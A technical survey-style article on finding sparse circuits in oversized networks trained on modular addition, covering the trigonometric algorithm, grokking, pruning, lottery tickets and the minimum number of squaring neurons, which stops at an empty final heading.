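# Pruning and lottery tickets as ways to find sparse circuits in oversized modular arithmetic networks

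## Modular addition, the trigonometric algorithm and oversized networks

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, called the modulus and written (a + b) mod p. On a clock, where p is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Small neural networks trained on this task learn a method built from sines and cosines, which researchers have written down as a formula. The networks are usually much larger than the formula seems to require. Pruning, which deletes weights or neurons from a trained network, is one way to look for a small part that can do the task. Another comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. Modular addition is a good test for both approaches because researchers already know what method the small part should use.

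### The task and grokking

Most experiments use a prime modulus p, such as 59, 97 or 113. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs, few enough to check a network on every one. Each input number is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a one in that number's place and zeros elsewhere. This encoding doesn't show that 6 comes after 5, so the network has to learn any ordering from the training examples. The network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer c, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. Experimenters train on a random share of the pairs and keep the rest as a test set.

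Networks in this setting often generalise late. Power and colleagues first reported this effect in 2022 and called it grokking. A network fits its training pairs perfectly but fails on unseen pairs for a long time before it learns to answer them correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied grokking in a small transformer at p = 113, trained on 30% of the pairs (about 3,830). Training accuracy reached 100% almost at once, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs) and then rose to nearly 100%.

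They split the run into three phases. The network memorises the training data until about epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it builds the sine-and-cosine circuit, while the test loss hardly changes. From then until about epoch 14,000, weight decay, a constant pull of every weight towards zero, removes the memorising parts, and test accuracy jumps only during this cleanup. Pruning before the cleanup therefore starts from a network that still contains the memorising parts.

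The delay depends on the set-up. With 60% or more of the pairs in training, Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised immediately, but with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Their transformers also needed weight decay or other regularisation. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found the same delayed generalisation without regularisation, using plain gradient descent on a simpler network, a perceptron with one hidden layer.

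### The trigonometric algorithm

For a whole number k from 1 to p − 1, let w = 2πk/p. Multiplying a number by w turns it into an angle. Adding p to the number adds 2πk to the angle, which is k full turns, so numbers that are equal mod p land on the same point of the circle. At p = 113, for example, 150 and 37 share a point for every frequency k.

The algorithm first replaces a with the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b with the pair cos(wb), sin(wb). A network can do this easily because a one-hot vector picks out one column of the first weight matrix. The matrix therefore works as a lookup table and can hold any function of the input, including cosines and sines.

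Next it adds the angles, through the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This is the hard step because each term multiplies a function of a by a function of b, and a weight matrix can only add up fixed multiples of its inputs. The network's nonlinear parts must compute the products.

Reading out an answer takes the same kind of identity again. For every candidate c,

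cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so the step is linear. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) states the identity that (a + b) mod p is the value of c that maximises this cosine, for any nonzero k.

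A single frequency is therefore enough in principle, but the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one. At p = 113 the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Changing k only changes which wrong answer comes second. Adding several frequencies widens the margin. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but low at k = 52. When the five frequencies their network used (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are added at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 for every pair of inputs and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6, which widens the margin from under 0.002 to about 2.4.

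### The evidence from a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by reverse-engineering their trained network. The network takes the three-symbol sequence "a b =" as input and gives its answer at the equals sign. An embedding turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads carry information from a and b to the last position, where a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes it. Each neuron passes on positive input and replaces negative input with zero. Finally, an unembedding matrix produces the 113 logits.

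A Fourier transform of the embedding, which splits its weights into waves of different frequencies, had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those, the key frequencies listed above. The path from neurons to logits also relied on these five. Multiplying the neurons' output weights by the unembedding gives a 113 × 512 matrix, which had a rank of roughly 10. A cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency reproduced this matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size. Projecting the neuron activations onto those ten directions gave multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance.

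Individual neurons also fit the trigonometric algorithm, though less closely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those 433 neurons' activity with the quadratic expressions raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and by itself had a lower loss than the network. Deleting the key frequencies from the logits ruined performance, while deleting everything else did no harm.

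Other tests support the finding. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reran the network with its released weights, and it got all 12,769 pairs right. Four more networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from other random starting weights ran the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. The number of key frequencies also depends on how the network is trained. A transformer trained on 80% of the pairs used only two, while networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used eight or nine.

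### The same algorithm in a perceptron

Much of the work on pruning uses perceptrons, which have no attention, and there the products come from the neurons alone. Gromov's network has N hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. (Papers often describe it as a two-layer network, counting its two weight matrices.) He wrote down exact weights that solve the task. A neuron with frequency w receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are its phases, the offsets of its two waves. Squaring this gives

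1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Only the fourth term is useful. The neuron's outgoing weight to answer c is cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying this weight by the fourth term produces a term ½cos(w(a+b−c)) that contains no phase, so it adds up across neurons. The other terms still contain phases, so they cancel over many neurons if the phases are spread around the circle. Gromov found that trained networks come close to this solution and approximately satisfy the phase condition.

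Extra width in this construction adds more copies of each frequency, with different phases, and no new features. Gromov calls this redundancy, but the extra copies improve the cancellation, so any attempt to prune them has to account for that effect.

Perceptrons can also use more frequencies than the transformer. Gromov's trained networks covered the full range. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, one per neuron, if it maximises its margin, which is the gap in score between the right answer and the best wrong one. At p = 113 that would be 56 frequencies, while the transformer used five.

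### Clocks and pizzas

Networks do not all combine the angles in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers at p = 59 and described two variants. In the "clock", the network multiplies sines and cosines as above. In the "pizza", which they found after fixing the attention to a constant, the network averages the two points on the circle and recovers the sum from the direction of the midpoint. The score for c becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)). The extra factor shrinks towards zero when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, so a single frequency fails on those pairs. Their pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle of its embedding kept and 91.4% with three, while the clock network got 100% with three. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division in *On the geometry and topology of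 representations*. They examined both kinds of network, including models that Zhong and colleagues had released, found the same disc of midpoints in each, and concluded that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In both variants the network scores c by a cosine of w(a+b−c), so the term "trigonometric algorithm" covers both.

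### Counting the parameters

The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report are enough to count their transformer's adjustable numbers, its parameters.

| Part of the network | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 113 numbers and "=" | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Embedding of the three positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention queries, keys and values | 3 × 4 heads × 32 × 128 | 49,152 |
| Attention output | 4 heads × 128 × 32 | 16,384 |
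| Into the neurons, with biases | 512 × 128 + 512 | 66,048 |
| Out of the neurons, with biases | 128 × 512 + 128 | 65,664 |
| Unembedding | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives about 220,000 parameters for a nearly identical transformer at p = 97, which agrees with the total for this network. That total is about 59 parameters per training pair. By contrast, a formula with only ten numbers, five frequencies and five weights, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output.

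That comparison understates what a network needs to run the formula, since a network cannot hold a cosine as one number. It has to store a value for each of the 113 inputs, and it needs several neurons at different phases for each frequency. The fair comparison is with the smallest number of neurons that could run the algorithm. Even so, the network looks larger than necessary. Ten of the 128 embedding dimensions would be enough for the sines and cosines at five frequencies. The 433 neurons that each follow a single frequency average about 87 per frequency, though frequency 14 has only 44.

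Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured the excess differently. They trained one-layer transformers at p = 97 and counted how many directions of each weight matrix they had to keep for the outputs to stay within 10% of the originals. They needed 27 to 53 directions before generalisation and 8 to 13 afterwards.

This evidence suggests that a small circuit is possible but doesn't show that one exists. A matrix can have rank 10 without containing a single zero, because the ten directions may be spread thinly over all 512 neurons. In that case, deleting directions is different from deleting neurons. One result even hints that the algorithm tends to be spread out. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many individual weights to exactly zero, and none of those runs grokked. They speculate that the penalty made the network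 sparse in its neurons at the expense of sparsity in its frequencies, which would be a problem for pruning if true.

### Algorithm and circuit

An algorithm is a procedure, and the trigonometric algorithm can be described without mentioning any network. A circuit is the set of neurons and weights that carries out the procedure in a particular network. Nanda and colleagues' five networks, which had different key frequencies, ran the same algorithm on five different circuits. A single oversized network may contain many groups of neurons that could each run the algorithm alone.

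Knowing the algorithm also leaves open much about how the network's parts carry it out. Adding angles is the same as multiplying complex numbers of length one, and an ideal multiplication, with one factor held fixed, turns small circles into small circles. Fuentes and colleagues found that the transformer's neuron layer does not do this when its inputs are varied continuously. At all five key frequencies it typically stretched the circles into ellipses about twice as long as they were wide, and at k = 42 it flipped them over on about 21% of the points sampled. These variations lie between the whole-number inputs, so the distortions don't cause any wrong sums. Still, two circuits could agree on every sum and differ in these ways.

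### A score for single-frequency neurons

Studies of these circuits need a way to tell how purely a neuron follows one frequency. The usual one is the inverse participation ratio, or IPR, which Gromov brought over from physics, where it measures how tightly a wave is confined. Take the list of weights between a neuron and the p possible values of one input, and compute its Fourier transform, with coefficients ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and so on. Then

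IPR = Σ|ŵᵥ|⁴ / (Σ|ŵᵥ|²)²

where both sums run over all the coefficients. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, compute it for each of a neuron's three weight lists (from a, from b and to the answers) and average the results. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has a general version with an adjustable exponent, of which the fourth power is the common case.

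Suppose the modulus p is 5 and the five coefficients have sizes 0, 3, 0, 0, 3. This is a pure wave, which appears twice because a standard Fourier transform splits a real wave equally between a frequency k and its mirror image p − k. The fourth powers add up to 162 and the squares to 18, so the IPR is 162/18² = 0.5. Adding some noise to the other coefficients, say 0, 3, 1, 1, 3, lowers it to 164/20² = 0.41. If all five sizes are equal, the IPR is 0.2, the minimum possible value, 1/p. At p = 113 the minimum is below 0.01.

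A neuron devoted to one frequency therefore scores about one half. Some papers separate the sine and cosine parts instead, and then the same wave can score anywhere from 0.5 to 1 depending on its phase, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained one-hidden-layer ReLU perceptrons at p = 113 and found mean scores of 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in networks that generalised without the delay, both near what single-frequency neurons should give. However, Mehendale and Chopra saw the IPR rise in all their networks that never grokked, so a rising score does not prove generalisation.

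### Extraction and explanation

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a perceptron with 128 squaring neurons at p = 97. Partway through training, the 65 strongest directions of its first weight matrix were enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy, but keeping the output scores within 10% of the original's took about 122. A reduced network can thus still add correctly when its output scores differ substantially from those of the full network. Whether pruning, a learned mask or retraining can extract a small subnetwork that still performs modular addition is therefore a separate question from whether that subnetwork shows what the full oversized network was computing.

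## What counts as a subnetwork, a lottery ticket and a circuit

To extract a small part of an oversized network, researchers first mark which weights stay and which go. They do this with a mask, a list of zeros and ones. In the notation of Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ the list of all its weights. The mask m has one entry per weight, and the subnetwork is

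f(x; m ⊙ θ)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight of 0.7 stays at 0.7 if its mask entry is one and becomes 0 if the entry is zero.

A subnetwork is whatever part of a network a mask keeps, whether or not it performs well. A lottery ticket is a subnetwork that performs well when trained from its original starting weights or, in the stronger version, without any training. Calling a set of neurons and weights a circuit is the largest claim of the three, because together they must carry out an algorithm.

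A mask can also have one entry per neuron. In Gromov's perceptron at p = 113, every hidden neuron has 113 weights from a, 113 from b and 113 to the answers, so removing one neuron sets 339 weights to zero. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) calls a network masked by weight a weight-subnetwork and one masked by neuron a neuron-subnetwork.

### Four choices in every method

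*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) splits pruning into three decisions: how to choose the mask, what to do with the weights it keeps and what to do with the weights it removes. A fourth decision, what sort of part to remove, comes before these.

A part of the network can be a weight, a neuron or a connection between larger components, such as the link from an attention head to the neuron layer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) searches over connections.

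Methods choose which parts to keep by their size, by a greedy search that removes whichever neuron matters least, or by gradient descent. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask entry that can only be zero or one, so Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, allow values in between during the search and add a penalty that favours zeros.

Researchers usually replace a removed part's activity with zero, but some use its average activity or its activity on a different input. In Gromov's perceptron, the choice between zero and the average can change the accuracy a given mask produces. Each squaring neuron outputs the constant 1 plus four waves that average to zero over all pairs of inputs, so its average activity is 1. Through the neuron's outgoing weights, that constant adds cos(wc + φ₃) to the score of every answer c, whatever a and b are. In the full network,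 the spread of phases cancels these additions. Setting some neurons to zero can disrupt this cancellation, while replacing them with their averages preserves it.

The remaining weights can keep their trained values, be trained further (fine-tuning), or be reset to earlier values and retrained (rewinding). The main methods combine the four choices as follows.

| Method | Parts removed | Basis of the choice | Replacement | Remaining weights |
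|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Weights or neurons | Smallest size | Usually zero | Kept, sometimes fine-tuned |
| Greedy pruning | Neurons | Least harm to performance, one at a time | Zero or average activity | Kept |
| Learned mask | Weights or neurons | Gradient descent on the mask | Usually zero | Kept |
| Rewound ticket | Usually weights | Usually smallest size after training | Zero | Reset to starting values, then retrained |
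| Strong ticket | Usually weights | Usually gradient descent on the mask | Zero | Left at random starting values |

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

By 2018 researchers could often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, yet the resulting small networks learned poorly when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin suspected that the starting weights were the cause. They hypothesised that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps.

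They looked for such a subnetwork by training the full network, removing the smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their values before training, and training again with the mask fixed. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets. They mostly pruned in rounds (iterative pruning), removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. This leaves about 21% after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen.

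Frankle and Carbin tested a perceptron with two hidden layers and 266,000 weights on classifying handwritten digits. Tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and tickets with 3.6% still matched the full network. One-shot pruning also produced winning tickets, but iterative pruning found better ones at small sizes. As a control, they kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. At 21%, the original tickets reached their lowest loss 2.51 times as fast as these controls and were half a percentage point more accurate, so the mask alone did not explain their performance. Zhou and colleagues later found that the starting weights mattered mainly because of their signs. Tickets trained well even when every kept weight in a layer started at the same size, provided each had its original sign.

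*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that resetting to the starting weights did not produce winning tickets in two larger image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Rewinding to the weights from training step 500 in ResNet-18 and step 100 in VGG-19 gave subnetworks that beat the full networks.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) traced the failures to randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights with different random orders, then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rises along this line, the copies have reached separate solutions. The sparsest tickets matched the full network only when their copies reached the same solution. The small digit network passed this test from the start.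 Tickets from ResNet-20 passed from step 500 (0.8% of the way through training), and those from the larger ResNet-50 passed from about 5.5%. This suggests that early rewinding helps because a mask made for one solution may suit another badly.

Networks for modular addition are small, and Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) rewound theirs all the way to the initial weights in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*. They also did this for "grokked tickets", whose masks they took after generalisation.

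### What a rewound ticket inherits

If a pruned network keeps its trained weights and still adds correctly, that is direct evidence that those weights can perform the addition, although the full network may not use them in the same way.

A rewound ticket is a new network. It shares a mask and some starting values with the old one, but its final weights come from a second training run. Suppose the old network used frequencies 14 and 35, and the ticket's neurons follow waves at 14 and 52. The ticket shows that its mask and starting weights can lead to the trigonometric algorithm, but a researcher would still have to examine the old network to learn which frequencies it used.

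In practice, a lottery ticket can learn a solution similar to the pruned one it came from. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) reports that a ticket's starting point lies in the same basin of attraction as that pruned solution, and that the ticket learns a very similar function. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, also found that tickets return to the same regions on image tasks, and they conclude that no one could have found these tickets without first training the dense network. The procedure doesn't guarantee this similarity, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

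One reason for the resemblance is that a mask carries information. Zhou and colleagues took only the mask, a set of zeros and ones, from a trained digit network and applied it to the untrained starting weights. This raised accuracy from about 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%. Their explanation is that "masking is training": magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that were already shrinking towards zero, so it moves them in the same direction as training. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a perceptron with three hidden layers that classified pictures of clothing. With 90% of the weights removed and the rest untrained, masks from iterative magnitude pruning gave 64% accuracy, compared with 9% for random masks.

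In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) propose measuring a network's size by an effective parameter count, which is the number of weights kept plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data. The mutual information measures how much the data determined the mask. A random mask adds nothing, while a mask found by searching on the data can add a lot. Their theorem is about networks that fit noisy data, so it doesn't apply directly to modular addition, where the data are noiseless, but the same way of counting is useful there.

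In Minegishi and colleagues' perceptron, which adds modulo 67, a mask over weights can store far more information than a mask over neurons. A 67 × 500 embedding matrix feeds a 500 × 48 matrix that leads into the neurons. A mask over these two matrices has 57,500 entries, so it can store up to 57,500 bits. The answers to all 2,211 pairs in the dataset take about 13,400 bits, at log₂ 67 ≈ 6.07 bits each. The weight mask could therefore store the whole addition table about four times over, though a search wouldn't necessarily use it that way. A mask over the 48 neurons can store only 48 bits, enough for fewer than eight answers. If a neuron mask leaves a subnetwork that adds correctly, nearly all the information about addition must be in the weights.

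### Strong tickets

Training a mask alone might be enough for a network to learn a task. Zhou and colleagues froze the digit network at its random starting weights and trained only the mask. Accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 97.7% with ordinary training of the weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on a much larger scale with a method called edge-popup. Every frozen weight gets a score, and the network uses only the top-scoring share of weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores of all the weights, including the unused ones, so a dropped weight can return if its score rises enough. On the ImageNet photo-classification task, they kept 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50. This subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, equal to a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8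 million. The same Wide ResNet-50 with trained weights reached 78.1%.

These subnetworks are not very sparse. The best results came from keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. They also use the number of subnetworks to explain why strong tickets exist. Any given subnetwork is very unlikely to be good, but a wide network has so many that one of them almost certainly is.

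Malach and colleagues turned this idea into a proof. For any target network of ReLU neurons with bounded weights, a random network with twice as many layers and enough neurons very probably contains a weight-subnetwork that reproduces the target's outputs to within a chosen error ε. The extra layers are necessary to the construction because a mask can only keep or delete a weight and can't change its size. Suppose the target needs a weight of 0.30. A signal that passes through an extra neuron meets two random weights in a row, and their product acts as a single weight. With enough extra neurons, one of these products will be very close to 0.30, and the mask keeps that path and cuts the others. (A ReLU neuron blocks negative signals, so the proof uses two paths for each weight.)

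This first proof requires a network whose width is on the order of d⁵ℓ² for a target of width d and depth ℓ, according to *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026). For a target with two layers of 48 neurons, that is about a billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants. Pensia and colleagues reduced the requirement in 2020 by letting several random paths add up to one target weight. Twenty random numbers have more than a million possible subset sums, so one is likely to be very close to the target weight. The width then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues extended the result to attention and to transformers without normalisation layers in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025).

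Removing whole neurons from a random network is much weaker than removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that, with one hidden layer, it is equivalent to leaving the neurons random and training only their outgoing weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) showed that imitating even a single ReLU neuron this way to within an error ε requires a starting width of at least order 1/ε. These limits apply to random weights, but a trained modular addition network already has neurons that follow single frequencies, so pruning only has to select among them.

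The proofs don't provide a practical way to find the mask. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best mask for every problem. Christopherson and colleagues consider the existence of these subnetworks settled and extracting them the remaining difficulty.

### A random network masked until it adds

If a mask trained by gradient descent makes a large random network answer every modular addition correctly, does the random network contain the trigonometric algorithm?

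Correct answers alone don't show which method the masked network uses, because a stored table would give the same answers. But if a Fourier analysis finds a few key frequencies in the masked weights and cosines of w(a+b−c) in the scores, the masked network runs the trigonometric algorithm and has a circuit for it. Its remaining weights are unchanged from the random network, but that doesn't necessarily mean the random network already had the circuit.

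But the existence proofs apply to any target, so a large enough random network also has subnetworks for subtraction, multiplication and a table of wrong sums. If "contains" means only that some mask produces the algorithm, the random network contains all of these, and finding one reveals nothing particular about the network. Similarly, deleting letters from a long random string can produce almost any sentence, but the person choosing the deletions determines which one.

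A network should count as containing an algorithm if the algorithm's structure is visible before anyone applies a mask. Requiring the full network to perform the task already would be too strict, because it would exclude Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which built its circuit while it still failed on most unseen pairs. Training had put the waves into that transformer's weights. In a random network, a neuron's IPR averages about 2/p, or 0.02 at p = 113, far below the score of a single-frequency neuron, and the waves appear only when the mask is applied. The masked subnetwork therefore has a circuit, but the search created the algorithm by selecting from the network's random weights.

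The same doubt applies to masks learned on trained networks, and researchers can check it by repeating the search on random weights. Cao and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model, training a small output layer along with each mask. On labelling words by part of speech, their subnetworks scored 93.4% in the trained model and 71.5% in a fully randomised one, so much of the score did not depend on what BERT had learned. On identifying the grammatical links between words, the scores were 86.9% and 39.8%, so the trained weights contributed far more. *Break It Down* (2023) includes the same control, on the grounds that if subnetworks did equally well in a random model, their behaviour could not be attributed to anything the original model had learned. Minegishi and colleagues' mask search on modular addition falls between the trained and random cases, because it started from a network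 that had memorised its training pairs but had not yet generalised.

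## How few neurons the trigonometric algorithm needs

Before pruning a network, it helps to know how small the result could be. Most of the mathematics here comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which explains a trained 512-neuron perceptron with a formula for a single neuron. The same formula shows that three neurons can add every pair of inputs correctly, but only if their phases balance, and even then with a tiny margin.

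### A trained network with 512 neurons

The perceptron in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and adds modulo 23. It trained on all 529 pairs, so there was no test set and no grokking. Unlike Gromov's network, it uses the same incoming weights for both inputs. Each neuron therefore has 23 incoming and 23 outgoing weights, and the network has 23,552 weights in total.

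After training, each neuron followed a single frequency w. Its incoming weight for input a was close to α cos(wa + φ), and its outgoing weight to answer c was close to β cos(wc + ψ), where α and β are the amplitudes. The output phase ψ was twice the input phase φ, which is Gromov's condition φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ when both inputs share one phase.

The neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with about 46 neurons for each on average. Within a frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle and the neurons were nearly equal in size. (Which frequency a neuron ends up with depends on its random starting weights, a competition that the paper compares to a lottery.)

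### What one neuron contributes

The algebra is simplest for a neuron that squares its input. With both waves of size 1, the neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

and squaring this gives

2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]

Multiplying by the outgoing weight cos(wc + 2φ) gives the neuron's contribution to the score of answer c:

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

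The signal, cos(w(a+b−c)), is the only term in the brackets that doesn't depend on the phase. The offset term, 2 cos(wc + 2φ), favours the same answers whatever a and b are, and has twice the signal's amplitude. The mirror term, cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ), favours answers that move around the circle in the opposite direction to the correct answer as a + b increases.

The factor in front is the square of the one in the pizza variant. It multiplies all the scores equally, so it can't change which answer scores highest, but it shrinks them when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. If p is odd, the factor is never exactly zero, because that would require 2k(a − b), an even number, to equal an odd multiple of p.

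A single neuron can't add. Its activity is a square, which is never negative, so its scores are always a positive multiple of the same wave, cos(wc + 2φ), and it gives the same answer for every input.

### Three neurons are enough

Take three neurons of equal size at one frequency, with phases 0, π/3 and 2π/3 (0°, 60° and 120°). Doubling the phases gives 0°, 120° and 240°. Three equal waves spaced a third of a turn apart add up to zero, so the offset terms cancel. Multiplying the phases by four gives 0°, 240° and 480°, and 480° is the same angle as 120°. The mirror terms therefore cancel too, which leaves

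3 cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c))

For any odd prime p, the factor is positive and the cosine is highest only at the correct answer, so the three neurons get every pair right. At p = 23, they use 138 weights.

Two neurons can't cancel both terms. The offset terms cancel only if the neurons are equal in size and their doubled phases lie half a turn apart. But then their quadrupled phases lie a full turn apart, so the mirror terms add up.

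When p is 5 or more, two neurons are not enough, even with unequal sizes or other phases. If we place each answer c on a circle at the angle wc, a neuron with phase φ pushes the scores towards the angle −2φ, more strongly when it is more active. The answer closest to the combined direction of the pushes gets the highest score. Because activity is never negative, two neurons can only produce directions between their own, which cover at most half the circle, so some answers can never get the highest score. Three neurons a third of a turn apart can produce every direction.

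The minimum number of neurons depends on their type. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two neurons are enough if each outputs the sine of its input. A sine can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can raise or lower an output.

The three squaring neurons always give the right answer, but sometimes by a very small margin. At p = 23, the margin over the next-best answer is 0.11 when a = b, where the factor is 1, and about 0.0005 for the most nearly opposite pairs.

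The cancellation also fails if one of the three neurons is deleted. The three offset terms add up to zero, so the remaining two add up to minus the missing one. This leaves an offset term of size 2, as large as the remaining signal, and a mirror term of size 1. Two thirds of the signal remains, but at p = 23 the two remaining neurons get only six of the 23 possible sums right, whichever neuron is deleted, so accuracy falls from 100% to 26%.

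### What more frequencies add

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls a network fully diversified if it meets three conditions:

- Every frequency has the same number of neurons, N.
- Every neuron has the same overall strength. (The paper prints this as αβ², but squaring the input makes it α²β.)
- Within each frequency, the phases balance. If each neuron is drawn as an arrow of length 1 at the angle 2φ, the arrows add up to zero, and they do so again at the angle 4φ.

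In symbols, the last condition is Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0, summed over the neurons of one frequency. The printed formula mistakenly puts the sum inside the exponential, which can never be zero, but the proof uses the correct version.

The three-neuron group is the smallest one that balances in this way. With larger groups at every frequency, the paper's Proposition 4.2 gives the exact scores. The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) equals ½ + ½cos(w(a−b)), and multiplying the signal by this produces smaller waves that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b. Adding up all (p − 1)/2 frequencies turns each wave into a spike. If every neuron has strength 1, the score of answer c is

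(N/2) × [−1 + p/2 if c = a + b, + p/4 if c = 2a, + p/4 if c = 2b]

with all equalities taken mod p. Take 3 + 5 at p = 23, with three neurons at each of the 11 frequencies. The right answer, 8, scores 15.75. The false peaks at 6 and 10 score about 7.1, and every other answer scores −1.5. The margin is Np/8, or about 8.6, for every pair with a ≠ b, and it is larger still when a = b. Using 11 times as many neurons as the smallest network has raised the lowest margin from 0.0005 to 8.6, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is not nearly opposite at most of the others.

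The paper tested both kinds of diversity with 128 neurons of equal strength, using weights set by formula. With the phases spread over the whole circle, it varied the number of frequencies:

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

It then restricted the phases to part of the circle while still using all 11 frequencies. The imbalance in this table is the length of the average of the arrows at angle 2φ, calculated for phases spread evenly over that part of the circle.

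| Range of phases | Imbalance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 0.23 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0 to 1.2π | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 to 1.6π | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 to 2π | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The narrowest range does worse than giving all 23 answers equal probability, which would have a loss of 3.14. The range up to 1.6π also does worse than the narrower range up to 1.2π because its imbalance is larger. The loss follows how well the phases cancel, and spreading them wider doesn't always make them cancel better.

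### Removing the false peaks

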